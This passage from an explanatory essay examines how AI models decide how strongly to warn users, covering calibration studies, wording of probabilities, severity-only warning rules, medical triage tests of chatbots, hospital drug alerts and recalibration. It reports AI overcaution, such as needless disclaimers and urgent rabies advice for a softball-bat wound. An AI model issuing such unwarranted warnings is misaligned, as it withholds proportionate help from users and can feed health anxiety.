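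The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. The table shows scores for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty, so a model that got every question wrong would score about −1.

| | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
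|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 47 points | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 84 points | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 82 points | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 73 points | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Applying the threshold raised the scores of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69, even though their ECE was between 47 and 85 points. This strongly supports putting the comparison in software. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. At these penalties, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 91% to 99% of the questions it answers. The models' accuracy fell short of that on the questions where their stated confidence exceeded it. The remaining loss comes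 from the confidence estimates themselves, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it is larger than the improvement from applying the threshold.

The improvement is also less impressive because any rule that makes the models answer less often will raise their scores on an exam where they are usually wrong. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence was low, so the threshold made it abstain on roughly four questions in five. An assistant that warns everybody would do just as well if most plans ended badly. Wang and colleagues also report gains at low penalties and on the easier sets of questions, where abstaining on everything would give up many points. These gains are better evidence that the stated confidence is informative.

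RiskEval is about answering questions, and a model that always answers may still add plenty of warnings, since developers train assistants both to answer and to be careful. Its penalties were points in a prompt, and most of the ten models were smaller versions, not their developers' strongest. Wang and colleagues point out that the confidence a model states may differ from an internal estimate that better matches its decisions.

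### Giving a threshold or giving the costs

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about such internal estimates in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When the researchers added an option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the earlier round was by far the best predictor of which ones. A 10-point increase in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

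The researchers measured this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, after using a separate set of questions to correct them for overconfidence. To check that confidence caused the behaviour, they added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activity. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

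Acting on confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only slightly better than before. With a 10-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have lost 1.04 points per question. That is much better than the 2.99 it would have lost by answering everything, but worse than never answering. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Llama's behaviour was much closer to what Wang and colleagues found.

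The four models could also roughly follow a threshold. The researchers told them to abstain if they were less than a certain percentage sure, and raised that percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%, although the instruction called for an answer. If the researchers' fitted line is extended, GPT-4o would be as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 82% even when completely confident. If it were told to warn people unless it was 95% sure that a seller was honest, it would probably warn most people dealing with honest sellers.

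An instruction to abstain below a confidence threshold can work well on one model and poorly on another. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced frequent abstention at a threshold of 100%, and used the most effective one. A developer who relies on such an instruction has to test it on the particular model, and again after every update.

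The two studies may disagree because a model can follow a threshold but can't work one out from costs. Wang and colleagues gave the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, λ/(1 + λ), while Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues gave neither costs nor a threshold in their first abstention test, and the four models still abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. The prompt did encourage this by mentioning that some questions might have no correct answer and advising that "It's better to be safe than sorry". In the threshold test, abstaining meant getting advice from an all-knowing model, which sounds much more attractive than scoring nothing. Differences between the models may also have contributed, although both studies included large DeepSeek models from the same family.

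Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to testing the explanation directly. They presented the same decision in three ways that imply the same probability threshold. When the decision was whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, they could ask the model to act if the probability of disease was above 10%, tell it that a missed case was nine times as bad as a needless test, or offer it a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. They used thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The other decisions involved finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles and predicting the results of social science experiments.

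GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison of thresholds, acted close to the intended threshold in all three versions. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was worse still. The weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. Working out a threshold from costs therefore seems to be difficult for weaker models, but largely not for stronger ones. The weaker models also strayed from thresholds they didn't have to work out, so arithmetic wasn't their only problem.

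This experiment is also a better model of warnings than the quiz games are, because screening a patient, like giving a warning, depends on whether a possible harm justifies a small burden. Abstaining in a quiz means withholding an answer, so a habit of always answering needn't affect screening decisions. The match isn't perfect, since the 4.5% threshold for a firm warning on the $8,000 transfer is just below the lowest one tested, and the 0.83% threshold for a note is far below it.

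For the strongest models, one stated probability predicted the other 15 responses to a case over 90% as well as all the remaining responses together did. If this holds for harm to users, software that compares the stated number with a threshold should usually give the same warning as a strong model that weighs the consequences itself. Kumaran and colleagues found a weaker connection in older models, where stated confidence and corrected internal confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 and each predicted abstention independently of the other.

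Smolin and Wilder's results concern consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If a strong model believes the risk of fraud is 3% when it is 9%, it will add a note, whether the prompt gives it a threshold or a list of costs. The belief can also change from one conversation to the next. The researchers had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and state a probability after each attempt. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. The same $8,000 transfer could therefore get a note in one conversation and a firm warning in another. A developer who wants the warning to match the stated probability should ask for both after the same reasoning.

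### From the number to the words

Even if the assistant chooses the right warning, the user may misread it. Most people never ask for a percentage, so the warning will probably contain a word such as "unlikely" or "possible", and models attach higher probabilities to such words than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compared 19 models with a summary of 20 studies of human readers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51% for the models and 37% for people. People's numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to about 85%, and the models' numbers added up to about 96%.

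Asking the models to explain their interpretation made their numbers steadier but didn't remove the gap. The gap appeared about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive.

In the same study, the researchers gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 nano was off by 26.8 points, more than the 25 it would have been off by if it had answered 50 every time. Some models were also inconsistent in their choice of words. When Gemma 4 8B was given the same number five times, it used about three different words, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one.

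These averages cover the whole scale, and the errors may be smaller near zero. Even so, the best model's average error of 4.5 points is as large as the threshold for a firm warning.

The gap leads users to underestimate risks only if models mean the same thing by a phrase when they write it as when they read it, and they may not. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models sets of probability estimates and asked them to pick the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". All nine tended to pick phrases that overstated the likelihood, based on the ranges experts assign to those phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average with almost no bias in either direction, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. Most of the nine were small open models, so the result is weak evidence about leading assistants other than GPT-5.4. For a smaller assistant,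 the gap and the overstatement could partly cancel out, or one could outweigh the other. Neither study measured what users understood from a model's own warnings.

Giving the models the exact probability instead of a list of estimates didn't improve their choice of phrase, which suggests that they have trouble with wording rather than arithmetic. The stakes also had no consistent effect on the phrase, although the settings ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations. This fits the confidence-weighted rule, under which severity determines how strongly the assistant warns and the likelihood word describes only the likelihood. The lowest probability tested was 5%, so we can't tell from it how the models would describe the less likely risks that call for a note.

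A scale of seven phrases is too coarse for small risks. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%. For the $8,000 transfer, some risks in that range call for silence, some for a note and some for a firm warning. An assistant can avoid this by giving the number and the consequence together, as in "about 3 in 100 sellers like this one turn out to be frauds, and you probably wouldn't get your money back".

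The assistant will find it harder to convey how reliable the number is. The models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also had to describe how firm each estimate was, and they mostly used phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.40 for this, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 under a different scoring method. A user who reads "I'm somewhat certain" can't tell whether the 3% comes from thousands of similar cases or from a guess.

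### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave, and both companies ask for some form of honesty about uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (April 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of an assistant's errors, along with avoiding factual mistakes and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The clarification matters for the wire transfer because a user who asks how to pay a seller usually assumes the seller is real.

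Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes calibration part of the honesty expected of Claude. Being calibrated means conveying neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports, in both the stated probability and the wording. The confidence-weighted rule would be right for an assistant that fully met this standard. But an assistant can aim for calibration and still sincerely report a 3% risk when the true risk is 9%, so the aim alone doesn't justify the rule.

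Expressing uncertainty is also different from warning. "I can't be sure that this seller is honest" is true whether the fraud risk is 0.5% or 9%, so an assistant could add it to every transfer without helping anyone decide. OpenAI's aim of giving users the information they need is more useful when the stakes are high, because users know things about their own costs that an assistant doesn't. Spending $8,000 may be minor for one person and take all of another's savings. If the assistant states a calibrated probability, each of them can apply their own threshold, and the result about trusting calibrated numbers holds for both. Neither of them can tell, however, whether the number is wrong.

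## Setting the warning by severity alone

The severity-only rule bases the warning on the size of the possible loss and ignores the stated probability. The best argument for it is that an assistant has much better information about the loss than about the probability, and if only the loss is trustworthy, the warning should depend on it alone. For example, a user may have said that a transfer is for $8,000, while the assistant's estimate of the chance that the seller is a fraud is a guess that may be three times too low.

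Warning too weakly about the $8,000 transfer can do far more harm than warning too strongly, so someone who knows nothing about the seller has a reason to prefer the stronger warning. Setting the warning by severity alone also makes it more consistent. A stated probability can change from one conversation to the next with the model's reasoning, but the amount at stake doesn't, and a user can't weaken the warning by adding that a friend vouches for the seller.

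Setting the warning by severity alone would have cost less in one of the earlier examples, where the assistant understated every risk. Following its estimates cost $630 per transfer, against $360 for giving everybody a firm warning. The severity-only rule is the best one available if the calibration error could be large enough, a condition covered with the robust rule below.

### The price of false alarms

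When the harm is rare, most warnings under this rule go to people who aren't in danger. If 1,000 users each want to send $8,000 and 0.5% of the sellers are frauds, about 995 users are warned about honest sellers.

| Policy for all 1,000 transfers | Cost of the warnings | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Note | $20,000 | $28,000 | $48,000 |
| Firm warning | $200,000 | $8,000 | $208,000 |

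The firm warnings prevent four of the five frauds on average. They save $32,000 and cost $200,000 in delays and abandoned purchases, so each prevented loss of $8,000 costs the users $50,000.

That calculation assumes that people still heed the warning. A user who has seen the same firm warning before every honest purchase may click past it when a purchase is fraudulent. Let e be the share of losses that a firm warning prevents, taken as 80% so far. The firm warning costs $180 more than the note and prevents an extra e − 0.3 of the $8,000 loss, so it is worth giving only when the risk of fraud exceeds 180 / (8,000 × (e − 0.3)).

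| Losses that a firm warning prevents | Firm warning beats a note above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 11.25% |
| 40% | 22.5% |

If false alarms reduce the firm warning's effectiveness from 80% to 50%, its cost at a risk of 9% rises from $344 to $560, which is more than the $524 cost of a note. Users with dishonest sellers therefore lose more money because of the false alarms that other users received. All the figures in this example are invented, including the drop to 50%, but doctors in hospitals have ignored warnings on a large scale, as the record of drug alerts below shows.

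### The probability judgment inside the rule

A developer who wants to use the severity-only rule has to decide how large a loss must be before it calls for a note or a firm warning. Those cut-offs depend on how common the harm is. With the same two warnings at the same prices, and the same fraud rate for transfers of every size, the best cut-offs are these:

| Fraud rate | Silence below | Firm warning above |
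|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $13,333 | $72,000 |
| 3% | $2,222 | $12,000 |
| 9% | $741 | $4,000 |

A developer who tells the assistant to warn firmly about every transfer over $4,000 is acting as though 9% of sellers were frauds. The rule still relies on a probability, but it replaces the assistant's estimate for each case with the developer's estimate for all cases, which may not be written down anywhere. That can be an improvement, because a bank's records would give a better fraud rate than a language model's guess. But the rule treats a seller who demands payment to a stranger's account the same as a shop the user has bought from for years.

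Most harms are also harder to assess than a wire transfer. Nearly any plan or symptom could lead to disaster. A sore throat can be the start of a dangerous infection, and people die falling off kitchen ladders. An assistant that warned firmly whenever a terrible outcome was possible would do so about nearly everything, so the rule needs a test for when that possibility warrants a firm warning. Any sensible test depends on how likely the outcome is. A developer can avoid relying on likelihood only by using a crude trigger, such as a topic or a word.

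*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of crude warning triggers, both involving rabies. The disease is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so it ranks near the top of any severity scale. One test user said a dog had come close on the road and they weren't sure whether it had touched them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised the user to treat any area that might have been exposed to saliva and to contact medical authorities right away. Another user had a small, deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually urged immediate medical attention, and Alibaba's Qwen gave similar advice, while ChatGPT-5 identified the bat as sports equipment. The softball question was a deliberate trap, and the researchers note that different wording might change the result. Still, it shows that a severe disease can trigger an urgent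 warning even when the probability of infection is zero.

A severity trigger can also miss serious cases. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports on an Oxford experiment in which volunteers described medical scenarios to chatbots. One volunteer with a life-threatening scenario wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. An assistant can only go by the severity it recognises, which in medicine often depends on the user's wording.

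### ChatGPT Health and the cost of weighing the odds

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, is the closest thing to a test of the rule on real assistants. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February, tested the consumer health feature that OpenAI had launched that January. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and one with findings such as blood tests. The researchers submitted each of these 60 descriptions 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex and adding or leaving out two details: a comment from family or friends about how serious it was, and an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had chosen the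 right level beforehand, and for half of the descriptions they had settled on a single one. The results for that half were:

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When explaining this advice in the asthma scenario, it listed a mildly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted the sign because the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the other scenario, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), it recognised the condition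 but called it early or mild.

The severity-only rule forbids this kind of reasoning. Once an assistant has seen a sign of respiratory failure, it may not weaken its warning because it thinks the failure is probably not imminent. The rule would also have protected patients from the effect of reassuring comments. In cases where the physicians had accepted two adjacent levels of care, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when a comment from family or friends was added, up from 3.3% without one. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

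In the mildest cases, which needed only monitoring at home, ChatGPT Health already recommended too much care 65% of the time. This was mostly a visit to the doctor within weeks, and never a trip to the emergency department. A rule that sent everybody to the emergency department would have caught all 33 missed emergencies, but it would also have sent the patients in the other 416 responses there unnecessarily.

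In the sore-throat scenario, when the description gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 13 of 16 responses, typically because it couldn't rule out strep, a bacterial infection. When the description included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it gave the right advice all 16 times. The negative test makes strep less likely but no less serious, so an assistant that followed severity alone would have to ignore the test.

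The same study also tested something close to a severity-only warning. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that offers help and links to the American suicide and crisis line. Because the possible outcome is death, the banner should appear whenever a user reports suicidal thoughts. Even a severity-only warning needs a reliable trigger, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions of such patients. For one patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. It was also more reliable for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for patients who had. OpenAI's method for deciding when to show the banner isn't public, so the cause is unknown.

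### How much the 52% can bear

The emergency figure comes from four descriptions of two conditions, with 16 variants of each description. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. The study is therefore good evidence that the system underrates these two conditions while the emergency is still developing, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

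Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test with the original 60 descriptions, but without the 16 variants, on six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had no access to ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models underrated the four emergencies in 17% of responses, always in the asthma version that gave symptoms only. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten descriptions with a single letter.

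All the free answers counted as errors recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour level. Many of these answers were conditional. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now and be seen the same day, and that they should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models under test, converted each answer into one of the four levels and scored only the main recommendation. The researchers caution that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring.

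Their physician reviewer also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If the reviewer is right, most of the 33 errors were reasonable advice, and sending the patient there would have been a false alarm. The severity-only rule can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how likely the patient is to get worse.

Conditional advice is a serious alternative to the rule. If the patient owns a glucose meter, the assistant doesn't have to estimate the chance of ketoacidosis. It can tie the strongest warning to a meter reading and let the patient check whether it applies. In the wire transfer, the assistant could tell the user to stop if the name on the account doesn't match the seller's. Of the 720 free answers, 60% tied more urgent care to information the model didn't have. Such advice fails if the user skips the check, and no experiment here measured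 how often that happens.

OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. Riddle reports that a spokesperson said the study didn't represent how people actually use ChatGPT. According to the health-technology site DHInsights, the company welcomed the research but argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context over several turns. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the system works this way, but answer that their descriptions were clearer than anything real patients write, so the test was, if anything, easy. Neither side has tested the claim. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with several turns and scripted patient answers the most important missing experiment in this literature.

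The more recent *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems, though it still allows only one message. The study put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three general chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered in their own words, and two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty of the questions described emergencies, a much broader sample than four.

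| | Emergencies given too little urgency | Other questions given too much urgency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 11% |

The last column covers only the 100 questions that weren't emergencies, because advice about an emergency can't be too urgent. Most people with minor problems got proportionate advice, so these chatbots clearly don't set their warnings by severity alone. They still missed between four and eleven of the 50 emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5's miss rate of 8% is much lower than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the gap doesn't measure progress because the questions, scoring and models all differ.

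The even mix of questions also makes false alarms look less important than they would be in practice. If only 10 of every 1,000 health questions were emergencies, an assistant with ChatGPT-5.5's error rates would treat about one emergency with too little urgency and about 79 other questions with too much. Making the assistant more cautious to catch that one emergency would cause more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary appointment, and on whether people start to ignore the advice.

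### Disclaimers and unnecessary caution

The simplest severity-only warning is a standard disclaimer attached to every answer on a subject, whatever the details of the case. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models stated that they weren't qualified to give medical advice. They asked each model 500 common patient questions three times. The statement appeared in 26.3% of answers from the single 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 12.4% of answers in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The yearly averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash still included the statement in 57% of its answers in 2024.

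Even when disclaimers were common, they didn't match severity very well. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in 4.8% of answers about acute emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines and their interactions. The pattern was more sensible for medical images, where the models added more disclaimers to images that showed signs of disease.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the fall doesn't mean that assistants stopped sending people to doctors. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, which tested four models on 227 real patient questions in July 2025. They found that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional, at least if symptoms persisted, and that the advice was more urgent for more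 urgent cases. Similarly, three of the models in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an evaluation of questions about low back pain, included a health disclaimer in every answer to a text question. Across all models, however, only 28% of answers to questions involving an image included one.

For mild cases, these referrals come close to a severity-only warning. Reis and colleagues rated 77 of the 227 questions as suitable for self-care or a later visit. Claude Sonnet 4 plainly recommended seeing a professional in all but 26 of its answers, so at least 51 of those 77 questions got that recommendation. Telling nearly everybody to see a doctor does little to identify who needs to. Disclaimers can be just as uninformative. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases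 and found almost no relation between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful.

Guo, Du and colleagues argue that unneeded caution harms people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because every "see a doctor to be safe" feeds their compulsion to check. They also list physical harms, such as skin damage from excessive washing, needless tests, and avoidance of clinics for fear of infection. Citing earlier surveys, they say that 30% to 50% of people who look up symptoms online have health anxiety. If so, a false alarm does more than trivial harm to many of the people who receive one.

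The researchers' own evidence is thin. They asked three models 21 questions drawn from the experiences of two of the researchers, who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one researcher labelled the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its answers, ChatGPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. A second person labelled ten of the answers and often disagreed with the first on other points, such as whether an answer was balanced. The study can't show how often assistants are too cautious, and the researchers didn't look for answers that were not cautious enough.

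They also answer the best objection to their view, which is that caution prevents more harm overall because a missed emergency is so much worse than a false alarm. They grant that erring on the side of caution may be acceptable while models are bad at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, because such models need a low threshold to catch the dangerous cases, even though it brings false alarms. The same argument supports the severity-only rule, and it gets weaker as models get better at telling the cases apart.

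### Severity in hospitals, guidelines and weather warnings

Hospitals have used severity-based warnings for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software checks it against a list of interacting drugs and shows an alert for any match. The alert depends on the pair of drugs and how bad the interaction could be, and usually not on the particular patient's risk. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

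Sorting alerts by severity helps. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One showed every alert as an interruption. The other interrupted doctors only for the more serious interactions and showed the rest in the background. Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital with tiers didn't let doctors go ahead with those orders, which explains the 100%. The comparison covered only two hospitals, and accepting an alert isn't always the right decision. It still suggests that the severity-only rule works better with a short list of strong warnings and a precise trigger, such as two named drugs on one order. An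 assistant reading a user's loose description of a plan seldom has a trigger that precise.

Panels that write medical guidelines face the assistant's problem, since they must often advise doctors when the evidence is poor. Many use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation normally needs good evidence, but Andrews and colleagues (2013), in the fifteenth paper of the *GRADE guidelines* series, describe five exceptions, two of which depend on severity. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment that might help in a life-threatening condition, as the World Health Organization did with the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza. It may also strongly advise against a treatment that might cause a catastrophe, even if its benefits are fairly well established.

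An assistant could adopt the same two exceptions and set warnings by severity only if the outcome is catastrophic and the precaution is bearable. GRADE's history suggests that such exceptions come to be used beyond their intended cases. Alexander and colleagues (2014) looked at 289 strong recommendations from the World Health Organization and found that 160 relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. In a later paper, they concluded that many of these recommendations didn't fit any of the five situations.

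The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, bases its warnings on both severity and likelihood. Forecasters plot each expected storm on a grid by its likelihood and its impact, such as damage, disruption or danger to life. The position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. A red warning requires both a high likelihood and a high impact. Yellow covers weather that will probably cause minor disruption, and also weather that is unlikely but could be severe, so a disaster that probably won't happen still gets a warning, but not the strongest one.

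A similar grid for the wire transfer, with the original costs, looks like this:

| Risk of fraud | $400 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Silence | Silence | Firm warning |
| 3% | Silence | Note | Firm warning |
| 9% | Silence | Firm warning | Firm warning |
| 25% | Note | Firm warning | Firm warning |

For $80,000, the firm warning is right in every row, so an assistant could ignore its stated probability and still give the right warning as long as the risk is at least 0.45%. For $400, silence is right until the risk reaches about 17%. The stated probability matters most in the middle column, where an assistant that considered only severity would be wrong in at least two of the four rows, whichever warning it chose. Even there, a rough estimate is often enough, since confusing 9% with 25% doesn't change the warning, though confusing 3% with 9% does.

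## Correcting the stated probability from a measured track record

The discounted rule corrects the stated probability before comparing it with the threshold. It bases the correction on a record of how often harm followed each stated probability, not on the assistant's opinion of its own reliability. Statisticians call this recalibration.

### Fitting a curve to past cases

A developer collects cases in which the assistant stated a probability and the outcome later became known, then fits a curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. Ordinary software replaces each new probability the assistant states with the matching value on the curve.

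The usual curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, −3.48 at 3% and 3.48 at 97%. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the line is:

logit(q) = a + b · logit(p)

The slope b is the calibration slope described earlier. A slope below 1 makes extreme probabilities less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. The intercept a multiplies the odds by e^a, which raises every probability if a is positive and lowers it if a is negative. With b = 1 and a = 1.1, for example, the odds triple and 3% becomes 8.5%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which fits the same equation to prices on prediction markets, describes a as directional bias and b as a sign of whether prices are too compressed or too extreme. Platt scaling chooses the a and b that make the recorded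 outcomes most likely.

The 1,000 invented transfers used earlier can serve as a track record. The best fit is about a = −0.51 and b = 0.63, which corrects the stated 1%, 3% and 90% to 3.3%, 6.4% and 70%. The true frequencies are 3%, 9% and 70%. The corrected 6.4% is still too low, but it is above the 4.5% threshold, so those 100 users now get the firm warning they needed. The correction recovers the entire $18,000 that miscalibration had cost. A real developer would check the correction on transfers that were not used in the fit.

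Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets a to 0 and fits only the slope, 1/T, where T is the "temperature". Because the log-odds of 50% is 0, this method cannot move a stated probability from one side of 50% to the other. It follows that no temperature can calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, as Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*.

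Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down instead of a straight line. On the invented transfers it would return exactly 3%, 9% and 70%. But it can put several stated probabilities on the same step. Across Shen's 11 small models and two sets of questions, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. If 1% and 3% fell on the same step, every user in both groups would get the same warning.

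These methods can't make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they never reverse the order of two stated probabilities. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of grade-school science questions correctly, but its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 51% of the time. Correcting its stated probabilities can bring their average in line with its accuracy but can do little else.

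A stated 0% needs special treatment because its log-odds is minus infinity. Several studies replace it with one in a million before fitting. With a slope of b = 2/3, that becomes 0.01%, and the user gets no warning. But an assistant that rounds to whole percentages may state 0% for anything up to 0.5%, which the same slope turns into 2.8%, enough to call for a note. It is safer to count how often harm followed a stated 0%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* avoids the problem by excluding prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where tiny changes in price shift the log-odds a lot. Doing the same for the $8,000 transfer would exclude nearly all the risks on which the choice of warning depends.

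### Two assistants that both state 3%

Suppose the record of an overconfident assistant gives a = 0 and b = 2/3. A stated 3% has log-odds of −3.48, and multiplying by b gives −2.32, or 9%. The assistant therefore gives a firm warning instead of a note. The threshold for a firm warning falls from a stated 4.5% to a stated 1%.

Suppose another assistant's record gives a = 0 and b = 1.5. This assistant is underconfident, meaning its stated probabilities are too close to 50%. The correction lowers its stated 3% to 0.5%. At that risk silence is best, though it saves only $7 compared with a note. The next table shows the corrected risk and the right warning for several stated probabilities.

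| Stated | At face value | Corrected with b = 2/3 | Corrected with b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Silence | 2.8%: note | 0.04%: silence |
| 3% | Note | 9%: firm warning | 0.5%: silence |
| 10% | Firm warning | 19%: firm warning | 3.6%: note |
| 20% | Firm warning | 28%: firm warning | 11%: firm warning |

An assistant with unreliable probabilities should not always soften its warnings. Softening would be right for the underconfident assistant but wrong for the overconfident one, because a stated risk that is too low calls for a stronger warning. If the overconfident assistant left out its note entirely, the expected cost at the true risk of 9% would rise from $524 to $720.

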